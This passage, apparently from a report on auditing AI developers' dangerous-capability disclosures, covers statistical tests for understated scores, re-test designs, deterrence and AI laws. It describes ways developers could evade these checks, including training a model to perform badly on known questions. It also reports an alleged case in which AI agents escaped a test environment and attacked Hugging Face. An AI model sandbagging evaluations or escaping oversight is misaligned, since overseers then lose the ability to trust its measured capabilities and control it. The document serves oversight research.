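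The formula is only a guide for samples this small. Going from 37 results to 38 lowers the power from 81% to 77%, because a flag then requires 25 results below the limit instead of 24. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), which concerns audits for leaked test questions, warns that the textbook formula is least reliable when it gives a small sample size, and advises simulating the actual test instead.

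The assumption of an even split matters more. AI scores tend to climb towards a limit, so two-thirds of honest results could fall just below it. A test that assumed an even split would then wrongly flag an honest record 9% of the time with six results and 66% of the time with 37, so more data makes the error worse. With the correct baseline of two-thirds, the investigator would need about 70 results, not 37, to detect developers who moved 40% of their crossings.

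### When results are not independent

These calculations treat every result as a separate piece of evidence, but several results from one model can share the same weak prompts, the same snapshot or the same rushed team. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

DE = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of results per model and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of results by DE gives the effective sample size. Forty results from ten models, four from each, are worth 25 independent results if ρ is 0.2 and 16 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 10, one per model. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0 and 0.2, though with a wide range. Nobody has measured the figure for dangerous-capability scores.

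Results can also be correlated because they come from the same test. If the four near-threshold results from SWE-bench rise and fall together, Anthropic's record contains only three independent observations, too few for any finding to be statistically significant.

Questions within a test can be correlated too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions provided only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its true size, two honestly reported scores that differ only by chance will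 appear significantly different 33% of the time instead of 5%.

Standard formulas can overstate power when there are only a few groups of related results, even after a correction. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment with only 12 groups, therefore calculated power by simulation, using the same analysis it applied to the real data. An investigator with four or five groups has even more reason to use simulation.

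### Manipulation that the tests miss

Real manipulation may not produce the pattern that a caliper test is designed to find. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2022) simulated sets of 5,000 p-values in which no real effect existed and half the researchers p-hacked by choosing which control variables to include. Some p-hackers stopped at the first significant result, while others tried every combination of controls and reported the smallest p-value. The table shows how often three tests, each with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, detected each strategy.

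| Test | Stopping at the first significant result | Always reporting the smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial test of two narrow bands just below the cutoff | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Density test for a jump at the cutoff | 26.3% | 4.8% |
| Combined test of the whole curve's shape | 70.2% | 4.5% |

The binomial test, a close relative of the caliper test, barely beat chance even with thousands of p-values. It did better, at 22%, when researchers could change their p-values only slightly, because the altered results then piled up at the cutoff. Elliott and his co-authors left out the caliper test itself because unaltered p-values can also form a hump at the cutoff and produce a false positive.

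The first strategy resembles an AI developer rerunning an evaluation only when the score crosses a limit. The second resembles a developer always running an evaluation five times and publishing the lowest score. The second strategy shifts the whole distribution down and leaves no jump at the limit, so none of the three tests detected it more often than chance.

Withholding results was much easier to detect. When Elliott and colleagues assumed that only one in ten non-significant results reached publication, the density test's power rose to over 95% for both strategies.

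Some selective reporting is undetectable however much data there is. Faridani (2025) proves in *When is p-hacking detectable?* that always reporting the best of several results can produce exactly the same distribution as honest reports of different true effects. For example, if AI developers always published the lowest of five independent runs, their scores could look exactly like honest scores from weaker models, provided the models' true distances from the limit varied enough. The variation must include a bell-shaped component with a standard deviation of at least 0.9 standard errors, which is not much for models that improve with every release. Only separate evidence about the models' ability, such as a re-test, could expose the bias.

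Repeating a test only when its result crosses a limit leaves a jump in the distribution of results at that limit, which enough data would reveal. But Faridani shows that when true effects vary, no valid test has useful power if the share of manipulated results is around 1/√n, where n is the number of results. That share is about 16% with 37 results and about 41% with six, though these figures are only orders of magnitude. Faridani concludes that finding no manipulation is only weak evidence of honest reporting.

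### Testing many developers and thresholds

An investigator who tests ten honest developers at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a result would count as significant only if its p-value were below 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The investigator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05k/10, where k is its position in the ranking. The investigator then flags that developer and every developer ranked before it. The table shows the five smallest p-values from an invented set of ten. The other five are all above 0.05.

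| Position | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Without a correction for multiple comparisons, the investigator would flag five developers. The Bonferroni correction leaves one flag, and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four. Bonferroni suits a public accusation, where one mistake could do serious damage, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a decision about whom to re-test, where a false alarm wastes only some time and money.

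A strict correction for multiple tests can make bias in a small record impossible to detect. The smallest p-value that six near-threshold results can produce is 1/64, or 0.016. If an investigator tests four developers with six results each, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0125, so no developer could be flagged, whatever its results. Pooling the developers' results into one test avoids this problem but shows only whether the group as a whole is biased.

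The correction has to cover every test the investigator ran, including those that found nothing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing AI models, does this automatically by correcting across all pairs of models, not only those the user chooses to report.

### How often a flagged report is biased

Suppose that 10% of reports are biased and that a test has 30% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Of 1,000 reports, 100 are biased and the test flags 30 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 honest reports. Only 30 of the 75 flagged reports are biased, or 40%. In general, if b is the share of biased reports, w is the power and f is the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged report is biased is

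bw / (bw + (1 − b)f).

*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) applies the same arithmetic to drug trials. If 10% of candidate drugs work and the trials have 80% power, 36% of the positive results are false. In the example with 30% power, 60% of the flags are false.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a report is unbiased. The test misses 70 of the 100 biased reports, so an unflagged report still has a 7.6% chance of being biased, down from 10% before the test.

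Nobody knows what share of AI developers' reports are biased, but company accounts offer a rough comparison. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimate that 10% of large US public companies commit alleged securities fraud in an average year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). They estimate that only about a third of corporate fraud is detected, and that 41% of companies misreport their accounts, not counting clerical errors. Weak elicitation can happen without intent to deceive, so it could be more common than fraud. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed share.

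| Share of reports that are biased | Chance that a flagged report is biased, 30% power | Chance that a flagged report is biased, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 14% |
| 10% | 40% | 64% |
| 41% | 81% | 92% |

### Combining two signals

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal supports bias over honesty. It is the probability of the signal if the report is biased, divided by its probability if the report is honest. For the test above, the ratio is 0.30/0.05, or 6. To update the odds of bias, the investigator multiplies the initial odds by the ratio for each signal.

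With 10% of reports biased, the initial odds of bias are 1 to 9. One flag raises them to 6 to 9, which is the 40% already calculated. A second, independent flag of the same strength raises them to 36 to 9, or 80%. If the second test finds nothing instead, the investigator multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, and the probability falls from 40% to 33%. Counting only the tests that raised a flag could make almost any developer look biased.

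The multiplication works only if the signals are independent among honest reports and among biased ones. Clustering and rule changes often aren't independent, because an honest near-crossing adds to a cluster and can also prompt the developer to fix a flawed rule.

Suppose that among reports already flagged for clustering, a suspicious rule change appears in 60% of the biased ones and 30% of the honest ones. The second likelihood ratio is then 2 instead of 6, and the two signals together give a 57% probability of bias instead of 80%. To estimate the correct ratio, an investigator should compare rule changes only among models that came equally close to a limit. A re-test is a better second signal because it produces a new measurement instead of reinterpreting the old one.

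### Which extra data would help most

Adding models makes a clustering test more sensitive, but only slowly, and the test can't detect every bias. If scores are spread evenly around a limit and a developer lowers all of them by 5 points, about as many move into the band just below the limit as move out of it. The number in that band stays about the same, so adding models doesn't help the test detect the shift.

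Repeated runs and individual answers help more together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. With one run each and only average scores to compare, two models typically have to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Either averaging many runs or comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

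A re-test of the same model gains even more from repeated runs. In Miller's framework, the smallest gap that a comparison can detect with 80% power is

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + 2σ²/K)/n),

where n is the number of questions and K is the number of runs on each side. σ² is the chance variation in a model's answers to a given question, and ω² measures how much the gap between two models' true success rates varies from one question to another. In a matched re-test, the developer and the outsider put the same questions to the same model, so ω² is zero. The table uses Miller's example of 198 questions whose difficulty varies evenly from impossible to certain.

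| Runs on each side | Two different models | Matched re-test of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 points | 11.5 points |
| 10 | 7.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 6.7 points | 1.1 points |

More runs keep helping in a re-test, as long as the developer also averaged many runs, but they soon stop helping in a comparison of two different models. With individual answers, the outsider can calculate the error in the gap between the developer's score and their own instead of assuming it, though the gap itself stays the same. The outsider can also find questions that the two sides graded differently.

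One re-test with ten runs on each side would detect a 5-point understatement about 97% of the time, so it is much more useful than another few dozen published scores for judging a particular report. But it provides no evidence about the developer's other reports. An outside group that re-tested 20 scores could detect an average understatement of about 2 points if small differences in setup typically made the gaps between published and re-tested scores vary by 3 points.

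Tests of safeguards need far more prompts because failures are rare. Suppose a developer reports a failure rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated that eight common sets of test prompts would have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts in each of the two tests being compared. A smaller test can still check a rough upper limit on the failure rate. An outsider who sees no failures in 400 independent attempts can be 95% confident that the rate on such prompts is below 0.75%.

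### A plan to register in advance

An outside group could publish the following plan before collecting any data:

1. Name the developers, the kinds of test and a start date. Count only system cards published after that date, because the analysts have already seen the older results.
2. Ask one main question, which is whether developers report lower dangerous-capability scores than matched re-tests find. Choose 20 scores by lottery from cases where crossing a limit would still change a developer's safeguards. If a developer refuses access, record the score as missing, not as biased.
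3. Fix the rules for matching model versions, tools, questions and grading, and for handling refusals and cheating. Run each test at least ten times. Publish the first score and list every later correction.
4. Define the verdicts. The average gap is evidence of bias if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely on the side of understatement. Any bias is small if the whole interval is within 3 points of zero. Both can be true, and if neither is, the result is inconclusive.
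5. Treat clustering and rule changes as secondary evidence. Estimate the honest split from limits that have no consequences, and keep results from the same model or test together in any simulation. Give no verdict if the power to detect developers who move 40% of their crossings is below 80%.
6. Use Benjamini–Hochberg to choose developers for further re-tests, and Bonferroni before naming any developer as biased.
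7. Try the whole procedure on cases with known answers. Two sets of runs by the same team on the same model should show no bias, and the analysts should find a 5-point understatement that a colleague has secretly planted.
8. Give each developer a month to reply and to supply its logs. Then publish every result, including the clean ones, and every departure from the plan.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses similar trial comparisons and fixes its margins in advance. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes software that goes further than the fifth step by withholding all statistics when there are fewer than 15 items. That minimum alone would prevent a verdict on Anthropic's six near-threshold results.

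The trial run is worthwhile because auditors make mistakes too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two models in *Auditing the Audit*. Some of their edits to the test questions had never reached the scoring program, so the models appeared perfectly stable. Their repair introduced a second fault, which also made some measured changes exactly zero, and they noticed it only when they inspected the raw output. They had registered a fallback in case they couldn't finish a planned human check, and when they dropped that check, they withdrew the claims that depended on it.

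## Whether outside scrutiny deters biased reporting

A test that misses most biased reports can still discourage developers from producing them. A developer tempted to misreport has to weigh the gain against the chance of being flagged and the penalty that would follow, so the size of the penalty matters as much as the power of the test.

### When honesty pays

Suppose that misreporting gains a developer G, such as the value of an earlier launch, and that a flag costs it F in fines, lost customers or closer supervision. A test flags biased reports with probability d and honest ones with probability f. Misreporting is then worth G − dF on average and honest reporting is worth −fF, so honesty pays when

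(d − f)F > G.

With the 30% power and 5% false-positive rate used earlier, d − f is 0.25, so F must exceed 4G. If the power were only 10%, F would have to exceed 20G. A large penalty can therefore make up for a weak test, as long as the test flags biased reports more often than honest ones.

False alarms weaken deterrence, because a developer that may get flagged anyway has less to lose by misreporting. If the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 20% and the power stayed at 30%, the necessary penalty would rise from 4G to 10G. At a false-positive rate of 30%, no penalty would be large enough. Large penalties also hurt honest developers, who would lose an average of 0.2G on every report with a penalty of 4G and a false-positive rate of 5%.

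Regulators could reduce this cost by penalising a developer only after a re-test confirms the flag. The re-test described earlier, with ten runs on each side, detects a 5-point understatement about 97% of the time and wrongly flags about 5% of honest developers. If its errors are independent of the first test's, d becomes 0.291 and f becomes 0.0025. The necessary penalty then falls to about 3.5G and an honest developer's average loss to less than 1% of G.

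The condition assumes that the developer knows it is misreporting, so it does not apply to a rushed team that stops at the first workable prompt. The team's managers may still allow more time to avoid an embarrassing re-test.

### Random re-measurement in Gujarat

The decline of the gap in company earnings is weak evidence that scrutiny deters biased reporting, because the stock market also changed around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Field experiments provide better evidence because researchers can assign scrutiny at random.

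In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged an average of about 24,000 rupees, too little to cover proper measurements at most plants, and some probably skipped them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which made four changes:

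- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

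| System | Auditors' readings | Re-measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. The colleges' readings did not bunch as the auditors' did, so plants cleaning up just enough to comply cannot explain the bunching.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

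Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which chance could explain. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the average fall to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those extreme readings were genuine.

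The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Two comparisons offer clues, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect pay. At plants under the old system, auditors became more accurate soon after the colleges re-measured one of their clients, which suggests that the risk of re-measurement has an effect of its own.

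AI testing resembles the old audit system in Gujarat. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers ran 68% of them internally and funded some of the outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Hiring more outside evaluators on those terms would omit most of the changes Duflo and colleagues made. Gujarat's regulator could also make credible threats, because it had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment.

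### Guaranteed audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Olken randomly chose 283 and told them in advance that government auditors would check their project. The others faced the usual audit chance of about 4%. After construction, engineers dug samples from the roads and surveyed local prices and wages to estimate each road's actual cost.

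On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. The promise of an audit reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points, but almost 20% of spending in the audited villages was still missing. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which could not prove theft. In the deterrence condition, d is therefore the chance that scrutiny produces usable evidence, and that chance can be low even when an audit is certain.

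Olken also tried inviting the public to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither they nor anonymous comment forms significantly reduced the missing share overall. Publishing more system cards may likewise deter biased reporting less than sending a qualified tester.

### How a developer could adapt

Village officials who expected an audit gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some replaced one form of corruption with another. A developer that biases its results could also change its methods if it knows how outsiders look for bias.

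| Adaptation | Checks it weakens | What could still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Report scores further below the limit | Clustering tests | Re-tests and predictions from general ability |
| Replace numerical thresholds with judgement | Clustering tests | Comparing versions of the safety framework |
| Publish fewer scores or details | Arithmetic checks and clustering tests | The grid of missing tests |
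| Weaken elicitation | Arithmetic checks, clustering tests and re-tests that copy the developer's settings | Re-tests with stronger elicitation |

A false score chosen to evade one check can be easier for another to detect. Suppose a model's true score is 52% and the limit is 50%. If the developer reports 49%, the ten-run re-test has about a 65% chance of detecting the understatement. If it reports 47%, the score stands out less in a clustering test, but the re-test's chance of detecting the understatement rises to 97%.

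Re-tests remain the most effective check when developers adapt, provided that outsiders choose which scores to re-test by lottery after publication. Re-testing one score in five, as in Gujarat, would give a d of 0.194 and an f of 0.01 for a 5-point understatement, so F would have to exceed about 5.4G to deter it. Running the 30%-power test on every report would have a similar deterrent effect. The developer would have to keep the tested version available, and the outsiders would need some fresh questions in case the developer had trained the model to do badly on the known ones.

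In theory, a rule can encourage evasion even when the regulator observes the results directly. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator that sees only a sample of a system's behaviour and wants terms that keep compliant companies in the market and make the others stay out. They prove that such terms exist if and only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of failing systems must also fail.

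Setting a separate limit for each test can break this condition. Suppose a regulator allows a score of at most 50% on a virology test and 50% on a hacking test. Model A scores 70% and 20%, and model B scores 20% and 70%, so both fail. A developer that sent each question to one of them at random would average 45% on both tests and pass, without making either model safer. If the regulator banned every result that such a mixture could produce, it would also reject a developer that honestly reported 45% on both tests for a single model.

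A limit of 80 on the sum of the two scores would close this loophole, because model A, model B and the mixture all total 90. But it would allow a model that scored 75% on virology and 0% on hacking. Regulators may therefore have to accept a less precise rule to make it hard to evade. The theory also assumes that companies respond rationally to incentives. Singh and colleagues tested it on fairness and misleading patterns in data, not on dangerous capabilities.

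### What a misleading report can cost

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. It also bars large developers from misstating whether they follow their own safety framework. PolicyRisk notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect many honest mistakes.

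The California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) limits the penalty to $1 million per violation and allows only the state's attorney general to sue. With d − f at 0.25, a single maximum penalty would deter misreporting only if the gain were below $250,000. A model that earned $1 billion a year would earn that much in about two hours. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent unless a court finds many violations.

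New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that violations, including false statements, would carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California and New York laws with a similar one in Illinois.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. On the same assumptions, that would be enough to deter misreporting that gains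 the developer up to €75 million.

A misleading public system card would fall under that ground only if the developer also supplied it in reply to a request, but the Commission can fine a developer for breaking its other duties under the Act. Weak elicitation could also become a legal problem. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU's code of practice, requires state-of-the-art elicitation so that developers do not underestimate their models.

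No one seems to have been penalized under SB 53 as of early December 2026. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Forensic tests could give the attorney general a specific reason to investigate.

The closest case so far relies on older laws. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had promised strict control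 and constant oversight of such tests and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

The caption of the California attorney general's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The central accusation concerns safeguards and monitoring, so the case may not establish what consequences a developer would face for reporting a misleading test score. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

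The case also shows how hard it can be to get evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a state with subpoena power has trouble getting a developer's internal records, outside researchers are unlikely to do better.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). These are allegations, as are California's claims, but defending either suit could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.

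### Reputation and responses to outside findings

Damage to a developer's reputation could also hurt it more than the fine. In Olken's experiment, criminal charges were rare, but auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, which could shame officials in front of their neighbours. This effect depends on naming the people responsible, so GAO's anonymised results for four chatbots put little pressure on any one company.

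There is little public evidence that outside findings force companies to act. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the paper's criteria for significant risk. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a broader set of 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

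Companies may have fixed some problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so the true response rate could be higher than 14%. The findings also concerned hazards in the models, and a company might react more strongly to an accusation of misreporting. Even so, this record gives developers little reason to expect a large penalty from an outside report alone.

### Whether scrutiny punishes openness

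Scrutiny could backfire by making it safer for developers to disclose less. In a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader argues that the law's ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Forensic tests create the same incentive, because a developer that publishes more results is more likely to be flagged. All 13 usable results in the earlier clustering table came from Anthropic, so only Anthropic could have been flagged. If each score is tested at the 5% level, an honest developer that publishes 20 scores has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 10% for one that publishes two.

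Minimum disclosure rules are the best answer to this objection. SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty, $1 million, for failing to publish a required document as for making a misleading statement, so a developer can't escape liability by publishing nothing. The Gujarat experiment is also somewhat reassuring. Plants faced closure for failing to submit an audit, and those under the new system submitted audits at about the same rate as the others (70% compared with 74% in the first year, and 70% compared with 64% in the second).

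The minimum disclosure has to be detailed enough to test. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law under which the government trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and verifies their claims. The report lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California faces in applying the law. If developers can satisfy the law with a verbal summary, those that publish item counts, runs and standard errors will still take on most of the risk of a false alarm. Requiring these details from every large developer would spread that risk and give investigators more to compare.

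A developer that publishes more than the minimum would still face extra scrutiny. Regulators could reduce that drawback by being lenient about errors the developer finds and corrects itself.
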